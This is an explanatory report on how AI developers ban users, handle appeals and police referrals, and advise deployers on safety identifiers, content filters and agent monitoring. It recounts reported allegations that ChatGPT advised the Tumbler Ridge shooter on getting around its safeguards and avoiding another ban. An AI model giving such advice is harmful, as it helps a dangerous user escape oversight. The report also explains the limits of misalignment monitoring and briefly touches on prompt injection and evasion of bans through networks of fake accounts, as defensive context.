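| Human review | Reviewers read some conversations before the company acts on a suspicious pattern | Trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context |
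| Warning | To users, and to API customers whose accounts pass a threshold | For certain violations, with a time limit |
| Limits on use | More sensitive filters; throttling | "Further restrictions", not specified |
| Suspension | Single accounts or whole organisations | Temporary, if someone may have taken over the account |
| Ban | Repeated policy violations, breach of terms, unsupported location | Policy violations, breach of terms, ignored warnings, incomplete identity checks |
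| Appeal | Form for banned users; email for warnings | Link in the notice or a general form, for bans and warnings |
| Return under a new account | In some cases, detections built around the banned user's methods | Bans on the user's other accounts; attempts to detect new ones |

### Keeping banned users out

People can often get around a ban by opening another account with a new email address. According to OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, people who deleted their own account may be able to reuse its email address after 30 days, but waiting doesn't restore an account that OpenAI deactivated.

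Commercial resellers are much harder to keep out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and cloud hosts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. When Anthropic banned one account, another immediately took its place.

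A developer can make new accounts more expensive to open by requiring a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. These requirements also turn away some honest users, and a reseller with enough customers can pass the cost on to them. When hundreds of accounts share a payment method or a server, blocking it may disrupt the network more than banning the accounts one at a time.

### How an appeal works

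A banned Claude user can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic's safeguards staff can then investigate. Members of an organisation on hold can request a review from the screen that notifies them of the hold. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data without contacting Anthropic, though the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

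OpenAI asks banned users to appeal through the link in the notification email. It asks them to give their user and organisation IDs, explain how they used the service, and include dates and card charges if they think someone else accessed their account. Users in the European Union also have a legal right to challenge some moderation decisions through the company's complaints system.

Users often complain that they can't find out what they did wrong. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, by ASI 启示录, describes a developer who lost a paid Claude subscription on October 3, 2026. Anthropic rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, then called the decision final. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported an automated rejection and asked to at least retrieve years of work. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again.

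These complaints are one-sided, and people who got their accounts back have less reason to post. Still, it's hard to contest an accusation without knowing what it is. A toxicologist who knew which question had led to the ban could show that she had asked it for her hospital work. Developers have some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would help offenders avoid detection next time. But they could address most of the complaint by telling banned users which rule they allegedly broke and when, without revealing the detection method.

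### Why Anthropic's bans rose to 11.4 million

Anthropic has published four half-yearly sets of enforcement figures. The percentages in the last two columns follow from its rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
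| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, from 1.45 million in late 2025 to 11.4 million in the July edition of Anthropic (2026). A broader definition does not explain the rise, because both figures come with the same wording. The wording had broadened one period earlier. Anthropic (2025) described the early 2025 figures as covering action against users who had violated its Usage Policy. The January edition of Anthropic (2026), which gave the figures for late 2025, added violations of the company's terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

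The new wording may explain part of the earlier rise, from 690,000 to 1.45 million. This is uncertain because the wording lists the grounds on which Anthropic may act, and the company doesn't say whether its earlier totals excluded bans for other reasons.

Anthropic may have enforced its regional restrictions much more heavily in 2026. It had tightened them in September 2025 because companies from places such as China were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). In mid-2026 the company described continuous, evolving systems for finding and banning accounts that break these rules, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban*. 24tv.ua's *Claude почав масово блокувати акаунти росіян* reported a wave of bans on users in Russia in May 2026, but it put the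 number affected at several hundred, far too few to make much difference to a total of millions.

Networks of fake accounts could explain more of the rise. If Anthropic closed all 20,000 accounts of one network every day and the network replaced them every night, that network alone would add about 3.6 million bans in six months. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by reason, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from such networks, regional enforcement, user growth or worse behaviour. The total of 11.4 million also counts accounts, so it could represent far fewer people.

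### Why overturned bans don't give the error rate

In late 2024, Anthropic overturned about 4% of the bans that users appealed and 0.14% of all bans. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong.

People who appeal aren't typical of those who lose their accounts. A spammer with 500 accounts will rarely bother to appeal, so errors are more common among appealed bans than among bans overall. But many innocent people never appeal, perhaps because they hardly used their free account or expect a form reply, and their bans count as correct in the 0.14% figure.

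Reviewers may also uphold a wrongful ban or give a second chance to someone who broke the rules. Appeals in a given period don't all relate to bans from that period either, since someone banned in December may appeal in January.

Automated accounts do the most to distort the share of all bans that are overturned on appeal. Suppose software had created 10.4 million of the 11.4 million accounts banned in early 2026, and the other million belonged to ordinary people, 50,000 of whom had done nothing wrong. If 42,000 of those 50,000 won their appeals, 0.37% of all bans would be overturned, as in the table, even though 5% of the bans on real people were mistakes.

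The share of successful appeals at Anthropic rose from 3.3% to 10.6% in 2026, possibly because the company made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. A single fault can also cause many wrongful bans at once. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, a reply mentioned a bug in June 2026 that had affected many users, though the number can't be confirmed from OpenAI's enforcement figures.

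A developer could estimate what share of its bans are mistaken by having staff re-examine a random sample, including bans nobody appealed, without telling them about any earlier review. If they found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000 bans on accounts that real people had used, probably between 2% and 4% of all bans on such accounts were mistaken.

Comparing developers is even harder because they count different things. OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions in its EU data, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. If one piece of content leads to several penalties, OpenAI counts each one. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some parts of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025.

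### Reports of child sexual abuse

Developers report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, through its CyberTipline. A report may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to law enforcement.

OpenAI submitted 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The count grew 79-fold in the first year and 69% in the second, but this doesn't show that abuse grew at the same rate.

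OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image, and its total includes reports that add information to an earlier case. If one person uploads the same image from three accounts, OpenAI may report it three times. The 2026 reports contained 126,226 pieces of content, slightly fewer than the number of reports, so at least 371 reports contained no image or video. Those reports may have supplied further details or concerned a child in danger.

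Counts also rise when more people use a service, when it starts accepting images, or when a developer looks harder. Anthropic's figures contain an example. In early 2025 it described using hashes to find known material, and reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC. By the end of the year it was also using classifiers, and its half-yearly count had reached 5,005. In the first half of 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. Hash matching accounted for 12,614, and 193 concerned other exploitation such as grooming. (These categories leave 254 reports unexplained.)

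Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the apparent tripling from late 2025 compares two different measures. A low count can also result from a developer not looking for the material. As with malware, estimating how common it is would require a random sample, and even that would miss material in traffic the developer can't inspect.

### When governments ask for data

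Developers initiate these reports, but governments also seek user data through subpoenas, search warrants and emergency requests. A subpoena may require a developer to hand over a user's name, email address or payment details, while investigators in the United States usually need a warrant to get prompts and answers.

From July to December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported the following requests. Both companies exclude US national security requests, which the law allows them to report only in broad ranges.

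| Request | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data | Anthropic received | Anthropic disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, without content | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Prompts, answers or files | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Its policy allows disclosure if the company believes it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, but the figures don't show why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data while investigators obtained a legal order. It notifies users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids notice or an emergency makes notice unsafe.

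In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, each roughly two to three times the number for the previous half-year. These figures exclude cases in which OpenAI contacted the police first.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and sibling at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educator and five students at the local secondary school before killing herself.

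OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

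CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported OpenAI's first public statement, in which the company defended having a high threshold for reporting users to the police. OpenAI argued that police arriving unannounced can distress the user and that wider reporting raises privacy concerns. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the shooting.

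When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. It reported that account to the police too. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the user may continue under an account that staff don't know to watch.

In September, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting around its safeguards, but the article didn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the advice reportedly included tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions",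 according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). If the claims are correct, OpenAI's failure included the advice ChatGPT gave her as well as the company's decision about whether to call the police.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Under its earlier rule, OpenAI sent conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers, who could contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes a separate procedure for self-harm, under which OpenAI directed the user to sources of help.

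By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, if they still see a credible and imminent risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

In a letter on February 26, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, which was before the attack. O'Leary didn't mention any search of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a search might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account to the police before the attack, depending on when the new criteria took effect. A developer that lowers its threshold has good reason to re-examine the most serious cases that fell just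 short of the old one.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those numbers. Anthropic's Transparency Hub doesn't include a count of the company's own referrals.

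### Whether developers should report more

The case for wider reporting is that a developer and the police each hold part of the evidence. OpenAI could see what Van Rootselaar wrote, but its reviewers could not know whether she had access to a gun. The police had previously removed guns from her home and later returned them, and they knew about her mental health problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* quotes Tracy Vaillancourt, a specialist in youth violence at the University of Ottawa, who called the decision not to refer Van Rootselaar to the police "a missed opportunity". A report in June might have led the police to look again at the guns, or it might have changed nothing, since they already knew the household.

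Requiring a threat to be imminent also works badly in such cases, because a threat can be serious long before anyone chooses a date. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent in June.

Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in the same article against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, including violent thoughts they would never act on. If they expect the police to be told, some will stop talking to a system that might have directed them to help.

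Wider reporting would also produce many mistaken referrals. Suppose reviewers examine 50,000 worrying accounts a year, and 20 of the users will go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognise 16 of the 20 and wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will report about 1,000 people to the police who would never have attacked anyone. Those mistakes may be acceptable if an officer phones the family and checks for guns, but much less so if armed police break down the door. The results are also hard to judge afterwards, because a visit that prevents a murder can look just like a visit to someone who would never have killed anyone.

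Rijo describes a case in Brazil in which a 36-year-old farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the allegations are true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

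If that is right, investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had suggested an idea or the user and the chatbot were developing a story. A developer that makes a referral should therefore be ready to supply both sides of the conversation, through whatever legal process the country requires. It also needs to consider where the information will end up, because the kind of report that protects a child in Brazil could get a dissident arrested in a country where the police treat criticism of the government as a threat of violence.

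No court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September, alleging that the company had flagged the account and chosen not to tell the police. The province wants the case to stay in the United States because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are there, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026).

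In November OpenAI argued that it shouldn't have the same duty as psychotherapists to warn the authorities about credible threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess danger, while OpenAI's reviewers see only what the user chose to type. But OpenAI had already brought in experts to help judge such threats.

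McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed. Unless the records become public, outsiders can't compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with the threshold that OpenAI's reviewers applied.

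## What developers advise businesses that build on their models

When OpenAI refers a ChatGPT user to the police, it can look up who holds the account. But if a 14-year-old types a threat into a homework helper that a tutoring company has built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI may not know who wrote it. The tutoring company has the pupil's name and school, may know that the class is writing crime stories that week, and can phone the school if it is worried.

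The tutoring company also knows what its product is for. A question about the fatal dose of paracetamol is routine in a nursing course but alarming in a children's maths app. A developer that serves both has to set its classifiers loosely enough to allow the question in the nursing course.

Developers ask deployers to run their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes deployers as "best positioned" to address the risks of their products, because they control the design, the user base and the flow of content. Google makes an app's owner responsible for knowing the app's users and the harm it may cause. This saves developers money, since deployers pay for the sign-up systems and the reviewers, but developers still need safeguards of their own. Anthropic admits in *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* that its safety features can fail, and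 calls committed partners "a second line of defense".

### Accounts, limits and testing

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* groups the company's suggestions into levels. At the basic level, a deployer stores an ID with each API call, gives each user an ID, considers requiring people to sign up, and explains what the rules allow. It also warns, slows down or suspends users who repeatedly break the rules. The tutoring company would need stored IDs to tell which pupil wrote the message that Anthropic complained about, and accounts to be able to suspend that pupil.

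At the intermediate level, the deployer limits what users can do. It can restrict them to a set of prompts, or have Claude work only from a fixed body of material. If a maths app offers only buttons for "give me a hint" and "check my answer", users have little opportunity to ask about malware, but pupils also can't ask why a method works, which makes the app less useful for tutoring. Anthropic offers free filters that check prompts in real time, but deployers have to request them. Customers on Amazon's Bedrock can choose to store prompts and responses themselves for later review.

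A June 2026 version of the page has an "Advanced" heading with nothing under it. The last level, "Comprehensive", has only one measure, in which staff review prompts that Claude or a moderation tool has flagged, and restrict or remove users with high violation rates. The order of the levels is a poor guide to what a deployer should do first, because a start-up with ten flags a day can read them all quickly but might need weeks to build a system of permitted prompts.

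OpenAI's *Safety best practices* gives similar advice and adds some detail. Requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk more than requiring only a log-in. Limiting the length of prompts makes it harder to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, which is known as prompt injection. Deployers can answer some questions with an existing support article instead of a new answer from the model. OpenAI also recommends that a person check outputs before anyone uses them, particularly computer code and anything where mistakes have serious consequences. Reviewers should have access to the original material, because someone who sees only a summary of a doctor's notes can't tell what the model left out.

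OpenAI and Google advise deployers to attack their own products before launch. Google suggests setting minimum safety scores before testing, which makes it harder for a company to lower its standard after a bad result. Google also points out that a low-stakes product can still be hard to protect. A haiku generator can do less damage than a tool that drafts contracts for law firms, but it may attract a much wider range of users, including some who want to break it.

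### Safety identifiers

Of all these measures, safety identifiers do the most to give the developer information that the deployer already has. If a tutoring company sends a code identifying the pupil with each request, OpenAI can tell when repeated questions about growing a pathogen come from one pupil rather than a whole biology class.

Without that code, one user's behaviour may cause everyone else in an organisation to lose access. OpenAI says that when its checks on the GPT-5 model repeatedly find high-risk requests from an organisation, it returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. If the organisation sends identifiers for its users, OpenAI can instead block the individual, or hold back that user's answer while it runs more checks. Under similar rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity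 checks*, the company may suspend a whole organisation that sends no identifiers. Where it has them, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier that it has cut off under the GPT-5 checks, which it may apply to suspicious biology or chemistry requests. Under the cybersecurity rules, by contrast, a customer can ask for access back before a seven-day limit expires. If OpenAI wrongly blocks a tutoring company's microbiology student, the company could give her a new identifier. But OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a company that does this may be unable to restore her access, while a company that doesn't check would let her back in without noticing.

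The scheme's effectiveness depends on the deployer's software. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so an app with both typed and spoken lessons has to send the code separately in each. OpenAI accepts a session code for visitors who haven't logged in, but a blocked visitor may get a new code just by starting a new session.

Anthropic lets deployers choose whether to send user IDs and asks them to hash any they send. Some deployers reach several developers' models through an intermediary such as Vercel. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how Vercel forwards one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the form each accepts. Vercel also does this when Microsoft, Amazon or Google hosts the model, at least for the combinations of model and host it lists. If one provider fails and Vercel sends the request to another, it includes the same identifier.

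Hashing doesn't fully hide an email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can run each one through the same standard function and look for matches. The tutoring company can prevent this by adding a secret key before it hashes, or by giving each pupil a random code. However, either method makes it harder for a developer to notice that one person is misusing two deployers' products, which it could do if both deployers hashed plain email addresses in the same way.

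### Moderation tools and filters

A deployer can use an identifier to see who sent a message, but also needs a way to find messages that may be harmful. OpenAI's Moderation API is a free classifier for text and images. The deployer decides whether to block, review or ignore what it flags, and can request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer.

Ordinary harm filters don't catch violations of a product's own rules. For example, a tutoring company may want to detect pupils who ask the model to write their whole essay. It could write a rule against this and give it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies text according to a policy the user supplies. Meta's Llama Guard is also an open-weight classifier for prompts and responses. Such tools matter most to a company that runs a downloaded model, because no developer is monitoring its traffic.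 The company also has to run and test the classifier.

Cloud hosts and developers differ in which safeguards they turn on by default. Microsoft filters both prompts and answers, blocking hateful, violent and sexual material of medium severity or worse. These defaults cover all the OpenAI models it hosts except the Whisper speech models, according to a Microsoft page from June 2026. Customers can adjust the thresholds but need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. In December 2025, Microsoft limited applications for full control to "managed customers" and was not accepting new managed customers.

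Google's API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google's *Safety settings* lists them as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google leaves them off because it considers the models' own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Deployers cannot turn off protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children. Amazon Bedrock customers that want similar filters configure them through a service called Guardrails.

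A company that moves its app from Microsoft's cloud to Google's API and keeps the default settings may therefore lose a layer of filtering, even if its own safety code hasn't changed. This isn't necessarily dangerous, since a well-trained model refuses much of what a filter would catch. But the company should test for the difference instead of assuming that both services have the same defaults.

Filters also differ in what they measure. The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google Cloud, describes separate scores for probability and severity. A filter configured in code blocks by default when either score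 reaches the threshold, while one configured in the web console uses only the probability score.

Turning off Google Cloud's filter removes the scores as well as the blocking. A deployer that wants scores without blocking, perhaps to decide which messages its staff should read, needs a separate setting that Google doesn't offer to everyone. Google also doesn't update the adjustable filter for model versions it has already released, so a company that stays on an old model keeps the old filter.

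For a product aimed at adults, the main obligations and options are these.

| Developer or host | Required of the deployer | Active by default | Advised or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Following the usage policy; telling users they are dealing with AI; qualified review of high-risk advice | Anthropic's own monitoring | User IDs, sign-up, restricted prompts, extra filters, human review |
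| OpenAI | Following the usage policy | OpenAI's own safety checks | Safety identifiers, Moderation API, log-in, attack testing, human review, a way for users to report problems |
| Google (Gemini API) | Following the prohibited use policy; keeping the product away from under-18s | Fixed protections against core harms; adjustable filters off | User IDs, limits on queries, classifiers, testing, a feedback channel |
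| Microsoft (Azure) | Getting approval before turning filters off | Filters at medium severity | Stricter or looser thresholds |

Anthropic's launch advice includes two "recommendations" for businesses: tell users about the AI, and have a professional review sensitive content. Its usage policy requires both for many products, so a business that reads only the launch advice could mistake these requirements for suggestions.

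### Products that children use

The tutoring company's choice of developer depends first on whether the developer lets it serve children. Under terms effective March 23, 2026, Google bars deployers from using the Gemini API in any app directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. That rules out a homework helper for schoolchildren, and possibly a language app for adults that is popular with teenagers. The terms also cover Google AI Studio and any Google developer services that refer to them.

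Anthropic restricts its own consumer products to adults, but in 2024 it began to allow other organisations to build products for minors on its models, giving tutoring and test preparation as examples. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, notes in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly. However, other companies may build Claude into products that teenagers use, and the deployer's safeguards could matter most for those teenagers.

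For products used by children, Anthropic lists age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and teaching children to use the product responsibly as safeguards. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it expects the organisations offering these products to use. The organisations must comply with laws such as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), state publicly that they do, and tell children that they are dealing with an AI.

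It is less clear how many of the technical measures are compulsory. Anthropic says that organisations "should" implement them and later calls them recommendations, but its child safety guidance describes them as safeguards it "requires". Anthropic may tell an organisation with many violations to adopt the measures, and may close its account if it refuses or if the violations continue. Anthropic also says it audits organisations periodically. It would be sensible for a tutoring company to treat the whole list as mandatory, because it could otherwise have to build an age check in a hurry while its account is at risk.

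OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires businesses to take "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and suitable for a child's age, but gives them some choice over which steps to take. Examples include filters, monitoring with a procedure for urgent cases, and age checks where the law or the product calls for them. OpenAI also recommends its newest flagship models, which have the latest protections. It may audit businesses, then warn or suspend those that can't show they comply.

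OpenAI gives deployers no such choice when they process the personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent. They must set up zero data retention first. This protects the children's privacy but prevents OpenAI from connecting worrying messages sent over several days. The tutoring company's own records and reviewers therefore matter more for the youngest users, and the company has to protect those records carefully.

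OpenAI has also published ready-made teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a small company doesn't have to write its rules from scratch. OpenAI says these policies don't include everything in its internal ones, and it encourages deployers to adapt them and combine them with other safeguards.

Guidance on child sexual abuse applies to every deployer, including those that don't expect children. The obligations Anthropic sets apply to platforms of any size. An adult can upload child sexual abuse material through the same button a pupil uses to upload a photo of her homework. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the Moderation API can't replace dedicated detection, since its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. A deployer that accepts images should consider perceptual hash matching, which can recognise a known image even after it has been resized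 or compressed.

A company needs both the matching technology and a list of hashes, and some suppliers provide only one of them. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, lets eligible companies license Microsoft's PhotoDNA through a free programme. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers a matching service that small businesses can install with little technical skill. US-based platforms that know of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC themselves. OpenAI recommends deciding in advance who reviews such material, who makes the report and who acts against the user.

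### Agents that act for a user

Suppose the tutoring company adds an agent that can email parents and rearrange lessons. The company can correct a wrong answer about algebra later, but it can't recall an email about one child's poor marks once the agent has sent it to every family.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what an agent must not do, including profiling people by sensitive characteristics, running fake accounts, flooding a crisis helpline and logging in with someone else's stored password without permission. The examples don't cover how a deployer can keep an agent within these limits.

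OpenAI's cybersecurity guidance is more practical, and most of it would suit the tutoring agent too. Under this guidance, the deployer's software compares each action the agent proposes with the task someone has approved. It refuses actions outside the task and holds ambiguous or risky ones until a person agrees. Separate controls limit which files and networks the agent can reach, and a log records what it does. If the review system fails, the agent stops. For example, if a teacher asks the agent to remind one family about a missed lesson and it prepares an email to 3,000 families, the software holds the email because the recipients don't match the task.

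OpenAI runs a further check, described in *Misalignment monitoring*, on whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The check runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action first, so an email, for example, may already have been sent by the time OpenAI stops the conversation.

How much protection a deployer gets depends on how it built its product. If it uses OpenAI's Responses API in a way that preserves context between calls, OpenAI can stop a conversation. If it uses the same API without preserving context, OpenAI can send an alert to an address the deployer has set up, but doesn't stop the agent. The monitoring doesn't cover the Chat Completions API. Two tutoring apps that use the same model and look identical to parents could therefore differ in whether they have this monitoring.

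When OpenAI stops an agent, it asks the deployer to halt further actions, keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they wanted. It also asks the deployer not to retry automatically. Programmers often write software to repeat a request after an error, but here a repeat could restart the behaviour that caused the alarm. An alert marked as paused doesn't prove that the agent has stopped, and for customers with zero data retention it may not give a reason. OpenAI advises deployers to keep human approval for consequential actions, since the monitoring can miss problems.

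### Reviewing 1,000 flags a day

Human review makes much of this advice expensive to follow. Suppose the tutoring service handles 200,000 messages a day and its software flags 0.5% of them. Staff then have 1,000 flags to review each day. At a minute each, that takes about 17 hours, or roughly three people's work every day of the week.

The company can reduce the reviewing work by sorting flags by severity. Severe flags concern possible suicide, abuse or violence. A reviewer needs about five minutes to read each of these conversations and decide whether to contact the school. For mild flags, such as swearing, the company looks at how often it has flagged the same pupil that week. The numbers below are invented.

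| Type of flag | Flags a day | What staff read | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | All, five minutes each | 150 |
| Moderate | 170 | All, one minute each | 170 |
| Mild, from 40 pupils with repeated flags | 200 | Each pupil's flags together, two minutes per pupil | 80 |
| Mild, from pupils flagged once | 600 | A random 30, one minute each | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 430 |

The work falls to about seven hours, even though severe cases get more attention than before. Almost all the time saved comes from leaving 570 mild flags unread. Suppose 1% of the 600 daily single mild flags are serious, because the software classified "nobody would notice if I stopped coming" as ordinary grumbling. There would then be 42 serious cases a week, and the random sample would find about two of them.

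Reading the other 570 would take another nine and a half hours a day and find five or six more cases, or about 100 minutes per case. A company that sells recipe advice might reasonably decide that this is too much work, while one responsible for children might well decide that it is worthwhile. Neither could estimate the time per case without the random sample.

The ranking also depends on what the scores measure. If the company sorts by probability alone, a message that is almost certainly an insult comes ahead of an unclear hint at self-harm. It could instead multiply the probability by a weight for the severity of the harm. An insult with a probability of 0.95 and a weight of 1 then scores 0.95, while a hint at self-harm with a probability of 0.2 and a weight of 50 scores 10. The company has to choose the weights itself, and a wrong choice can rank a whole category of messages too low.

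Repeated flags are good evidence of persistence, such as when a pupil spends a week trying to jailbreak the tutor. They are a much less reliable sign of a crisis, because a pupil in serious trouble may hint at it only once, while one writing an essay on the Holocaust may trigger a dozen flags. Siblings who share an account can also look like one troublesome user, and a determined offender can split his attempts between two accounts. A business should therefore never wait for a second flag before acting on a severe one.

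Daily totals also don't show what time the flags arrive. Many pupils do their homework in the evening, so if the reviewers go home at five, a threat typed at nine may sit unread for 12 hours, however high it ranks. The company could leave the mild flags until morning and send the severe ones to someone on call.

Nobody has yet looked at the 199,000 unflagged messages sent each day. If 20 of them are serious, someone who read a random sample of 200 every day would need more than three hours each time and would find a serious one about every 50 days. Giving pupils, parents and teachers a report button would probably uncover more for less work. OpenAI advises that every product have a reporting channel monitored by a person.

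### Whether deployers follow the advice

There is very little public evidence on what developers advise businesses that build on their models. The clearest example is an anecdote from *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, about an app with thousands of users whose operator had received a warning from OpenAI. The operator moderated some content but did not send every input through the Moderation API, because that would have slowed the app down. After the warning, the operator planned to check every input and ban repeat offenders, but expected this might take more than 14 days. Another user suggested sending user IDs so that OpenAI would be less likely to block the whole account, and the operator liked the idea.

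One post can't show how common this is, and people who receive warnings are more likely to ask for help than people who did everything right. But the operator's reasons would apply to many small companies. The delay affects every user every day, while a warning may never come. Sign-up forms and identity checks also drive away some customers before providing any benefit. The account also suggests that enforcement gets a deployer's attention when advice alone does not. However, two weeks of repair work would miss the seven-day deadline that OpenAI usually sets under its GPT-5 checks.

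Anthropic and OpenAI both claim the right to audit companies that serve minors, but their guidance doesn't include the number of audits or their results. They could publish useful figures without naming customers. For example, OpenAI could report the share of requests from consumer products that include a safety identifier, and the number of organisations that add identifiers after a warning. A high share would still need verifying, because a careless deployer can pass the software's check by sending the same identifier for all its users.

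## Help for users and verified access for professionals

People who use ChatGPT or the Claude app directly have to go to the developer for help, whereas a pupil who gets a disturbing answer from a tutoring company's homework helper can complain to that company. Some direct users want to report a harmful answer, some are thinking about suicide, and some are adults the software has misclassified as children. Security testers whose ordinary work sets off a safeguard can apply for verified access, which lifts some restrictions for users who have proved their identity and a legitimate purpose.

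### Finding a route and reaching a person

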